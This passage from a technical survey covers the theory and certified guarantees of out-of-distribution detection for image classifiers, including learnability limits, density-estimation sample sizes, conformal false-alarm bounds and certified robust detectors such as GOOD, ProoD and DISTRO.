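Garov and Chaudhuri allow any accept-or-reject rule and still find that disjoint supports are not enough to make OOD detection learnable. They also relax the definition of learnability so that the algorithm can decide as it goes how many examples to draw, with no limit fixed in advance. Even then, every algorithm has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) on some pair of disjoint sources, where α is the fraction of inputs that are OOD. If half of the inputs are OOD, this lower bound is 25 per cent.

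The proof relies on the gaps between examples. Suppose the ID source produces values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the OOD source always produces 2. A good detector should accept the whole interval, including values that were not among its examples. Now suppose the ID source skips a tiny stretch of the interval, and the OOD source always produces the same value inside it. If the stretch is short enough, the ID examples will almost certainly look the same as before.

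Let *a* be the probability that the algorithm accepts a value it has not seen. Its error is (1 − α)(1 − *a*) in the first situation, where it makes false alarms, and α*a* in the second, where it misses. Both equal α(1 − α) when *a* = 1 − α, and any other choice makes one of them larger. Accepting some unseen values with higher probability than others does no better, because the skipped stretch can lie where that probability is highest.

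This example also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They proposed that detection is learnable if each pair has a rule with low rates of both kinds of error and the class of rules is simple enough for ordinary learning. In the example, each rule accepts every value between 0 and 1 except one. This class of rules has a VC dimension of 1 and contains a perfect rule for each situation, yet no algorithm can reliably find the right one.

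Stronger assumptions make detection possible. The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's results for sources with disjoint supports. "Bounded" means that the algorithm is given an upper limit on the distance between any two ID inputs.

| Further assumption | Learnable if the sample size can adapt | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| A gap of known width between the supports | yes | yes, if the ID support is bounded |
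| An ID or OOD density with a known degree of smoothness | yes | yes, if the ID support is bounded |
| A convex ID support, in two or more dimensions | no | no |
| A convex ID support and an ordinary ID density, in two or more dimensions | yes | no |

If a gap of known width τ separates ID from OOD inputs, the algorithm can accept every input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never misses an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the ID support. This is the usual test of distance to the nearest training image, so the theorem gives a condition under which that test is reliable. Pixel distance is unlikely to meet the condition for photographs, since a copy shifted by two pixels can be further from the original than an unrelated picture is. A gap is more plausible in the feature space of a well-chosen encoder.

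The smoothness condition justifies a density threshold in a similar way. If the ID density is zero at every OOD input and can't change abruptly, it must also be low near those inputs, so regions where it is high are safe to accept. But the condition fails if images lie exactly on a thin surface in pixel space, because they then have no ordinary density. Convexity is also implausible for photographs, because averaging two of them gives a double exposure.

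Even the favourable cases can require impractically many examples. For a known gap τ in *D* dimensions, Garov and Chaudhuri divide the space around the ID support into cubes whose diagonal is τ. The algorithm accepts a whole cube if it contains at least one example. If no two ID inputs are more than *R* apart, there are fewer than (2√*D* *R*/τ)^*D* cubes, and the sample size that guarantees success grows slightly faster than this number. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with values from 0 to 1, *R* can be as large as 55.4. If τ is 5, the formula gives about 10⁹⁴⁹⁰ cubes, which is more than the number of possible digital images of that size.

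This number is an upper limit, and data that occupied only a few of the cubes would need far fewer examples. Garov and Chaudhuri add that their theory assumes the worst pair of sources for each algorithm, while nobody chooses benchmark datasets to defeat a detector. They suggest that average-case analysis might explain why detectors do better in practice than the theorems imply.

### The number of examples needed to estimate a density

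Estimating a density accurately also gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. The standard result in statistics concerns densities with a given smoothness *s*, roughly the number of derivatives that stay bounded. With *n* examples in *D* dimensions, the best possible mean squared error shrinks in proportion to

*n*^(−2*s*/(2*s* + *D*)).

This is a worst-case rate, so no method can beat it for every density of that smoothness. With *s* = 2, halving the squared error requires 2^((4 + *D*)/4) times as many examples. That is about 2.4 times as many in one dimension, about 360 times as many in 30 dimensions, and 2⁷⁶⁹ (roughly 10²³¹) times as many in 3,072 dimensions.

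A simple density estimator shows where the numbers come from. It counts the examples within a small distance *h* of a point, then divides by the total number of examples and the volume of the region. A larger *h* blurs the density, which for *s* = 2 contributes a squared error proportional to *h*⁴. A smaller *h* leaves fewer examples to count, so random variation contributes an error proportional to 1/(*nh*^*D*). Halving the first error means reducing *h* by about 16 per cent, which in 30 dimensions shrinks the region's volume by a factor of about 181. The sample must then be about 181 times as large to keep the same count, and twice that to halve the error from random variation too.

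Halving the squared error obtained with 50,000 images would take about 18 million images in 30 dimensions, and in 3,072 dimensions it would take more than anyone could conceivably collect.

The rate applies to the smooth densities that are hardest to estimate, but photographs have structure that an estimator can exploit. For example, neighbouring pixels usually match, and an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Flows trained on CIFAR-10 use less than half as many bits per dimension as a uniform density would, so they learn a great deal from 50,000 images. But a good average log-likelihood on photographs does not guarantee an accurate density for images of house numbers.

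### Estimates of intrinsic dimension

If images lie near a low-dimensional surface, the dimension in these formulas may be the images' intrinsic dimension rather than their number of pixel values. Pope and colleagues tested this with GAN-generated images of two dog breeds. At a fixed image size, they let 16, 32, 64 or 128 entries of the latent code vary, and a classifier needed more examples to reach a given error when more entries varied. With 128 entries varying, resizing the images to widths between 16 and 256 pixels hardly changed the number of examples needed.

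This is good evidence that the number of pixels isn't decisive by itself. But the task was to separate two known classes, which is easier than estimating a density. The pattern was also less regular for real images, since SVHN and CIFAR-10 differed less in difficulty than their estimated dimensions would suggest.

How much low dimension helps depends on how low it is, and estimates differ widely. Pope and colleagues estimate the dimension *d* of the surface the data lie on from how the number of points within a distance *r* grows, which is roughly as *r*^*d*. If an image's 20th-nearest neighbour is 15 per cent further away than its fifth-nearest, four times as many neighbours lie within 1.15 times the distance, so *d* is about log 4/log 1.15 ≈ 10. Their method gave estimates close to 10 for GAN images with 10 free latent entries, and between 7 and 13 for MNIST. *DeepSat* (2015) used the angles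 between neighbours as well as their distances, and obtained 16 for MNIST and 17 for CIFAR-10.

Diffusion models give much higher estimates of dimension. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) introduced an estimator similar to the one in the two-threshold detector. According to *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025), this approach gives 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and later work found that the neighbour-based method severely underestimates dimension. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) also used a diffusion model and estimated about 40 dimensions for FashionMNIST images shrunk to 12 by 12 pixels.

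The nearest-neighbour method could plausibly underestimate the dimension when the true value is high. In 150 dimensions, the 20th-nearest neighbour should be less than 1 per cent further away than the fifth. In a sample of ordinary size, both would be so far from the original image that the density could vary considerably between them, but the method assumes that it is constant. The nearest-neighbour and diffusion methods may also measure different things. A diffusion model at a low noise level can detect tiny variations in the edge of a pen stroke, which hardly affect the distances between whole digits. Sensor noise can add small variations in every pixel, so the estimate for a photograph may depend on the scale of measurement.

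The table shows what these differences would mean for density estimation, again with *s* = 2.

| Number of dimensions | Examples needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| 13 (highest neighbour-based estimate by Pope and colleagues for MNIST) | 19 times as many |
| 30 | about 360 times as many |
| 66 (diffusion estimate for the digit 1) | about 185,000 times as many |
| 152 (diffusion estimate for the digit 9) | about 550 billion times as many |
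| 3,072 (all pixel values of a small colour image) | 2⁷⁶⁹ times as many |

If the neighbour-based estimates are right, a large collection of digits could noticeably improve even a general-purpose density estimate. If the diffusion estimates are right instead, low dimension brings the figure down from 2⁷⁶⁹, but the method is still infeasible for most digits.

Other problems would remain even if the intrinsic dimension were very low. The estimator must first find the surface, and Pope and colleagues cite a proof that the number of examples this takes also grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension. A density along the surface gives no score to an image off it, so a detector also needs a measure of distance from the surface. If the surface has at least two dimensions, different images on it can share the same density, so the blind spots return. Changing the coordinates along the surface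 can still change how density ranks the images.

### Limits that more data cannot remove

With unlimited ID examples, the error in a suitable density estimate would vanish. Its scores would still depend on the coordinates and have blind spots, which arise even with the exact density. An algorithm given the exact ID support avoids the error of α(1 − α), but no finite sample is enough to determine that support for every possible source.

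Assumptions about the out-distribution can remove most of these limits. The grey squares have the same log-likelihoods as ordinary draws, but anyone who expects them can detect them by checking whether all the entries are equal. Knowing both *p* and *q* gives the best possible ranking in any coordinates. A weaker assumption, such as a known gap between the sources, is enough to rule out misses without specifying *q*, but avoiding false alarms may still take an impractical number of examples.

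Overlap between the distributions limits how well any detector can perform, even with more data and correct assumptions. In the earlier example with two normal distributions, the maximum AUROC is 0.921.

An operator can test some assumptions about the ID source on held-out images, but assumptions about the OOD source are harder to check because they concern images that may not have arrived yet. A million more training photographs would not confirm that every future outlier will be at least 5 units from them.

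## Guarantees that can be proved

The impossibility results apply to detectors that must handle any source of outliers. Narrower guarantees are possible. A limit on false alarms is the easiest to obtain because it requires only ID images.

### A limit on false alarms

A conformal p-value compares an image's score with the scores of held-out ID images, known as calibration images. If low scores are suspicious, the formula in *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on guarantees for generated designs, becomes

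p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below the new score) / (*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of calibration images. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent, the operator flags an image when p is at most 0.05. With 999 calibration images, this is the earlier rule of flagging an image that ranks among the 50 most suspicious of 1,000. If 31 calibration images score as low as the new one, p is 32/1,000 = 0.032 and the detector flags it. If 120 do, p is 0.121 and the image passes.

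The proof requires the calibration images and the new ID image to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. The condition fails if, for example, a hospital replaces its scanner after calibration. The scoring model must also not have been trained on the calibration images. The flow that Serrà and colleagues used gave its own training images better scores than unseen CIFAR-10 images, so a threshold set on the training images would have caused too many false alarms.

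The 5 per cent false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 999 images, the long-run rate will usually be between about 3.7 and 6.4 per cent. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that the p-values of different new images depend on each other because they share a calibration set. An unlucky set therefore raises the false-alarm rate for every image that follows. The paper gives a stricter method whose guarantee holds, with high probability, for the calibration set the operator has.

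A guaranteed limit on false alarms does not limit misses. A random score with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent misses 95 per cent of OOD images. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows in an experiment how much the two rates can differ under attack. The detector updates itself from its inputs and has a proved limit on false alarms. The adversary moved each outlier's features part of the way towards those of the nearest held-out ID example.

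| Share of the distance moved | Average false-alarm rate | Outliers detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 0.75 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The false-alarm rate improved even as detection collapsed. However, the adversary changed the features directly, so the experiment does not show that real images could produce the altered features.

### A limit on misses for one out-distribution

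An operator who has examples from an out-distribution can also limit the miss rate on that distribution. If the true miss rate is *r*, the chance of no misses among *N* independent images is (1 − *r*)^*N*. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N*,

because −log 0.05 is almost exactly 3. A detector that misses none of 1,000 images therefore has a miss rate below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. To show that it misses fewer than one image in a million, the operator would need about three million images without a miss.

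The limit applies to the test collection as a whole. If only ten of the 1,000 images show traffic signs, those ten limit the miss rate for traffic signs to about 26 per cent. The limit does not apply to images from other sources. The discriminator that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained on SVHN separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN perfectly, but did worse than guessing on LSUN. The limit also does not cover an adversary's images, because they are not random draws from the test collection.

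Choosing a detector by its test result also invalidates the calculation. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.3 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 1,000 images without a miss. If a developer tries 20 such detectors on separate test sets, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The developer has to test the chosen detector again on new images.

### Low confidence far from the training data

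A certificate covers every input in a stated set, so it can hold against an adversary. Several certificates put an upper bound on a classifier's confidence, which is its highest class probability. Outlier exposure uses confidence as its score.

Ordinary networks tend to be overconfident far from the training data. Most of them use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, so the network is linear within each region of its input space. Far enough out in a given direction, a single linear function applies, and the differences between the class outputs usually grow in proportion to the distance. If the outputs for two classes differ by 0.5*x*, the confidence is 0.73 at *x* = 2 and 0.99995 at *x* = 20, even if all the training data lie near zero.

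Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, corrected this by adding two density models, one for ID images and one for a broad collection of other images. Both are mixtures of Gaussians, and the training procedure keeps every Gaussian for the other images wider than every Gaussian for the ID images. With *M* classes and equal weight on the two sources, the confidence is at most

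(1/*M*) × (1 + (*M* − 1) × *p*(*x* | ID)/*p*(*x* | OOD)).

Far from the data, the wider Gaussians fall more slowly, so the density ratio approaches zero and the confidence approaches 1/*M*. In a one-dimensional example, the ID density has standard deviation 1, the OOD density has standard deviation 2, and both are centred on 0. The ratio falls below 1/90 beyond *x* = 3.72, so a classifier with ten classes has a confidence of at most 11 per cent there. The theorem also gives an explicit distance of this kind for images, and it holds for any classifier used in the formula.

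A second result limits the model's confidence throughout a ball around a chosen image, using the highest ID density and the lowest OOD density possible in the ball. Meinke and Hein used it to find balls around 200 images of uniform noise in which their CIFAR-10 model's confidence could not exceed 11 per cent. They then searched each ball for the image with the highest confidence. Outlier exposure's AUROC fell from 0.988 on ordinary uniform noise to 0 on the images from this search, while the certified model's stayed at 1.000.

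These certificates cover noise and very distant inputs, but most of the trouble comes from other images. Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image cannot be arbitrarily far from the data. Near natural images, a mixture of Gaussians is too crude to give a useful limit. In later tests on CIFAR-100 photographs, this model had a certified AUROC of 0, and an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 0.01 lowered its measured AUROC from 0.930 to 0.233.

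### Certificates around natural images

Those tests come from *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020), which introduced a method called GOOD. GOOD uses interval bounds to certify low confidence around natural OOD images. If each pixel value can change by up to ε, GOOD represents it as an interval, and each layer of the network turns the intervals it receives into new ones.

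Suppose two pixels have values *a* = 0.50 and *b* = 0.30, each can change by up to ε = 0.01, and a unit computes 2*a* − 3*b* + 0.2. Its ordinary output is 0.30. Its output is largest when *a* is 0.51 and *b* is 0.29, which gives 2 × 0.51 − 3 × 0.29 + 0.2 = 0.35. Its smallest output is 0.25. Repeating this through all the layers gives an upper limit on the confidence for every image in the set. Finding this limit requires no search, and no attack within the set can exceed it.

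The limit can be much too high because interval arithmetic treats the units as if they varied independently. If two units copy the same pixel, their difference is always zero, but the computed interval runs from −0.02 to 0.02. Such errors build up from layer to layer. GOOD therefore trains the classifier to have low upper limits on a large collection of outliers, which also discourages computations that make the intervals wide.

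In one example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 is given a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of its ten classes. The certificate proves that changing each pixel value by up to 0.01 cannot raise the classifier's confidence above 22.7 per cent, where the minimum possible is 10 per cent. Adversarially chosen changes within the same limit can make a classifier trained with ordinary outlier exposure highly confident.

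GOOD uses one network for both classification and detection, but interval bounds only work well on fairly simple networks. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) separated the two tasks in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. Their method, ProoD, trains a small discriminator with interval bounds and joins it to an ordinary classifier of any size. It combines the two outputs with the formula for the optimum of outlier exposure, using the discriminator's output as *P*(ID | *x*). Since the classifier's probability can't exceed 1, the combined confidence with *K* classes is at most 1/*K* + (1 − 1/*K*) × *P*(ID | *x*). If the discriminator's certified upper limit is 0.2 and there are ten classes, the confidence can't exceed 0.28, even if an adversary completely fools the classifier. The classifier kept its accuracy of about 95 per cent on CIFAR-10.

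Both papers report a guaranteed AUROC, which is computed using the model's confidence on unaltered ID images and the certified upper limit on its confidence for each OOD image. No attack within the stated radius can push the AUROC on those test images below this value. The table gives examples, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. One version of GOOD applies the upper limit to all training outliers, and the other to the easiest 80 per cent in each batch.

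| Method | ID images | OOD images | Largest change per pixel value | AUROC, unaltered images | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD, all outliers | MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.780 |
| GOOD, all outliers | MNIST | handwritten letters | 0.3 | 0.990 | 0.033 |
| GOOD, all outliers | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| GOOD, all outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.700 | 0.542 |
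| GOOD, easiest 80 per cent | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.856 | 0.423 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.01 | 0.983 | 0.533 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.766 | 0.173 |
| ProoD | nine kinds of animal from ImageNet | flowers | 0.01 | 0.969 | 0.575 |
| ProoD | nine kinds of animal from ImageNet | aircraft | 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.674 |

The guarantee is strong when the classifier is trained on house numbers and the outliers are photographs, but weak when it is trained on CIFAR-10, where improving the guarantee worsens ordinary detection. Requiring low confidence around every training outlier raised GOOD's guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.423 to 0.542, but lowered its AUROC on unaltered images from 0.856 to 0.700. One reason for this tradeoff is that some training outliers showed objects from CIFAR-10's own classes, so the classifier could meet the requirement only by becoming less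 confident about in-distribution images too.

ProoD's guaranteed AUROCs are low more because of the detector than the method of proof. Attacks lowered its AUROC to within 0.014 of the guaranteed value on every out-distribution in the main comparison, so a tighter proof could raise the guarantee only slightly.

A guaranteed AUROC can also overstate the protection an operator would get. Suppose most ID images have a confidence of 0.99, and the threshold that accepts 95 per cent of them is 0.5. An OOD image whose confidence is certified to stay below 0.7 will rank below most ID images, which helps the AUROC, but an adversary might still push its confidence above 0.5. Meinke and colleagues report that no method they tested, including their own, gave a useful provable limit on missed OOD images at such a threshold.

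Neither method certifies altered in-distribution images, so an adversary may be able to cause false alarms. Both also need a suitable collection of outliers for training. An image's certificate is valid regardless of where the image came from, but the limit is not guaranteed to be low for new kinds of outliers.

### Randomized smoothing with a denoiser

Interval bounds become useless in very large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. As *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines it, the method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If that label has probability *p* > ½, the result can't change for any alteration with a total Euclidean size below

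*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

The method's worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to the adversary's change. If 90 per cent of the noisy copies fall on the image's side, the boundary is 1.28σ from the image, so the adversary must move the image at least that far before the label loses its majority. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.32.

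An ordinary classifier does poorly on noisy images, which makes *p* small. Diffusion denoised smoothing removes the noise before classifying. As *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes it, the procedure mixes the image with noise as DiffPure does, choosing α so that (1 − α)/α = σ², then denoises the result and classifies it. Certified performance also depends on how well the classifier does on denoised images, which differ slightly from the photographs it trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports significant improvements from training the classifier to handle that difference.

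DiffPure has no certificate. Here the guarantee comes from the vote over noisy copies and holds for any denoiser; a poor one only lowers *p* and so shrinks the radius. Because *p* has to be estimated, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If all 10,000 copies agree and the permitted failure rate is 0.1 per cent, one can conclude that *p* is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ, or 0.38 for σ = 0.12. Changing every value of a 32 by 32 colour image by 0.01 moves the image by 0.55, so even this unanimous vote would not cover all the changes that GOOD and ProoD allow on CIFAR-10.

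Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) found in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* that, with σ = 0.12, 82.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images had a correct label and a certified radius above zero when a denoiser preceded the classifier, compared with 28.1 per cent for an ordinary classifier without one. These certificates guarantee that the label is stable within the radius, but not that the image resembles the training data. For example, if 99 per cent of the noisy copies of a house number are labelled "truck", the house number has a certified radius of 0.28.

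Their detector, DISTRO, places a diffusion denoiser before ProoD's main classifier and keeps ProoD's discriminator. To certify detection, they prove that the smoothed confidence changes by at most √(2/π)/σ per unit of distance. Within the radius *R*, it is therefore at most

*p* + √(2/π) Φ⁻¹(*p*).

This limit is correct but often useless. It is 0.80 at *p* = 0.6, and once *p* exceeds about 0.66 it is above 1, which rules nothing out because no probability can exceed 1. When *p* is ½ or less, there is no positive radius, and Franco and colleagues give the image a score of 0. That is the best possible score for an OOD image, although nobody has proved a limit of 0.

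The reported guaranteed AUROC of 0.890 for CIFAR-10 is therefore not comparable to GOOD's or ProoD's. Franco and colleagues apply the formula to both ID and OOD images. The limit always rises with *p*, so ranking images by either gives the same order, except for the images set to 0. The result mainly measures how well the smoothed confidence separates unaltered images. A worst-case version would fix one radius, raise every OOD image's score by the largest possible amount, and leave the ID scores unchanged or lower them. At a radius of 0.1 with σ = 0.12, that would add 0.66 to each OOD score.

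The guarantee that DISTRO inherits from ProoD's discriminator is sound. For changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value, DISTRO's average guaranteed AUROC was 0.595, almost the same as ProoD's 0.596. Under actual attacks, DISTRO scored 0.832 compared with ProoD's 0.642. But attacks on diffusion-based defences have often been too weak, so this improvement is less certain than the guarantee.

### Robust detectors since 2025

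The figures for GOOD, ProoD and DISTRO date from 2020 to 2023. Some newer work on robust OOD detection relies on attacks instead of proofs. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) trained a detector to withstand attacks on both ID and OOD images. They noted that earlier methods often protected only OOD images. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) introduced ROSS, which scores 25 noisy copies of an image and combines the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary.

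In a test with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, attacks changed each pixel value by up to 8/255 to make out-of-distribution images look in-distribution. Against these attacks, the best version of ROSS had an AUROC of 0.588, compared with 0.179 for the same underlying score without ROSS. However, the attacks followed the gradient of the underlying score, so an adversary who attacked the full ROSS score might do better.

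*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) gives a certificate for detecting adversarial images rather than OOD ones. It uses the margin, which is the classifier's highest output minus its second highest. Suppose the difference between any two outputs can change by at most 2 for each unit an image moves, and the adversary can move an image by at most 0.5 units. The difference can then change by at most 1. To change the label, the adversary has to raise a wrong class from below the correct one to above it, so the wrong class can end up ahead by at most 1. A detector that rejects every image with a margin of 1 or less will therefore catch every successful attack within that limit.

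The test also raises false alarms, because many ordinary images have small margins too. For standard networks, the provable limit on how fast the outputs change is too large to use, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a local value. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, their detectors rejected all the adversarial images tested, but only 62 to 82 per cent of these images met the conditions for a certificate. With a permitted change of 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6 per cent of ordinary images. Adversarially training the classifier reduced this to 32.2 per cent. The test would accept a house number that the classifier confidently labels as a truck, because the margin is large.

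### Distance to the nearest training image

All of these certificates limit how a score or label can change around a given image, but they do not prove that an accepted image resembles the training data. A classifier could be confident about an image unlike the training data and stay confident throughout a large ball around it.

If a detector accepts an image only when it lies within a pixel distance τ of some training image, every accepted image is guaranteed to be that close to the training data. This holds for any input, including an adversary's, in any number of dimensions, and requires no assumption about distributions. The detector can also certify its rejections exactly. If an image is 5 units from the nearest training image and τ is 3, no change smaller than 2 can make the detector accept it.

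An image within τ of a training image may still differ from it in an important way. Suppose the training image is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Brightening every value by 10/255 moves it by √3,072 × 10/255 ≈ 2.17, although a viewer would hardly notice. Changing all 48 values in a patch of 4 by 4 pixels by 0.3 moves it by only √48 × 0.3 ≈ 2.08, but could hide or alter a small detail that determines what the picture means. Any τ large enough to allow the brighter image also allows the one with the altered patch.

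An operator can set τ with conformal p-values, using each calibration image's distance to the nearest training image as its score and treating large distances as suspicious. This limits false alarms and keeps the exact certificate for accepted images. But the calibration images determine τ, which may be large. If a training photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.1, the photograph is 5.5 units from a flat grey square of the same average brightness, so a detector with τ = 6 would accept the square.

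Distance between an encoder's features could be insensitive to brightness but sensitive to the patch. The certificate would then prove that the input's features are close to those of a training image. To conclude that the content is also close, we must assume that the encoder never gives similar features to images that differ in important ways. But encoders discard information, and an adversary can search for images whose important differences lie in what the encoder discards.

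### A "certificate of trust" for scientific predictions

In *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, Raonic, Mishra and Lanthaler (2026) call a score from a diffusion model a "certificate". They study networks that predict physical quantities, such as humidity 12 hours ahead. The diffusion model learns the joint density of inputs and correct outputs. For a new input *x*, the score is the joint log-density of *x* and the network's prediction. A low score is meant to warn of a large error.

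Including the prediction clearly helped in tests on simulated fluid flow. The density of the input alone was highest for a collection on which the network made large errors, while the joint density of input and prediction tracked the errors well. Across five scientific tasks, the joint density's AUROC for identifying predictions with large errors averaged 0.945, ranging from 0.808 on brain tumour scans to 0.999 on one set of fluid simulations. Four other scores computed from the same kind of diffusion model averaged between 0.906 and 0.927. Unlike the AUROCs above, these measure how well a score detects images with large prediction errors, whatever their source.

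The paper also gives a mathematical argument for the score, which it describes as heuristic. If the average error on the training distribution is 0.0001, at most 1 per cent of draws can have an error above 0.01, since otherwise the average would be higher. The paper then assumes that the joint density never exceeds 1 and divides 0.01 by the density, which gives a limit on the error that falls as the density rises. A smoothness assumption allows the prediction to replace the unknown correct output.

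This argument does not explain why density should predict error. Dividing by a number no greater than 1 cannot lower the limit, so the new limit is no tighter than the 0.01 already established for the same draws. Densities can also exceed 1, as in one of the paper's examples, which has a log-likelihood of 19.78. Most importantly, the 1 per cent refers to draws from the training distribution, so the argument does not limit errors on inputs from other distributions. Raonic and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may fail in practice and rely on experiments to support the method.

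The paper therefore supports the weakest of the three kinds of claim, a measured average on particular datasets. Its threshold, set 1.5 standard deviations below the median score of a few training examples (32 in one experiment), also has no proved false-alarm rate. Raonic and colleagues mention that conformal calibration could replace this rule. With 32 held-out examples, flagging only inputs that score below all of them would limit false alarms to 1 in 33, or about 3 per cent, but it would not limit the error of any prediction that passed.
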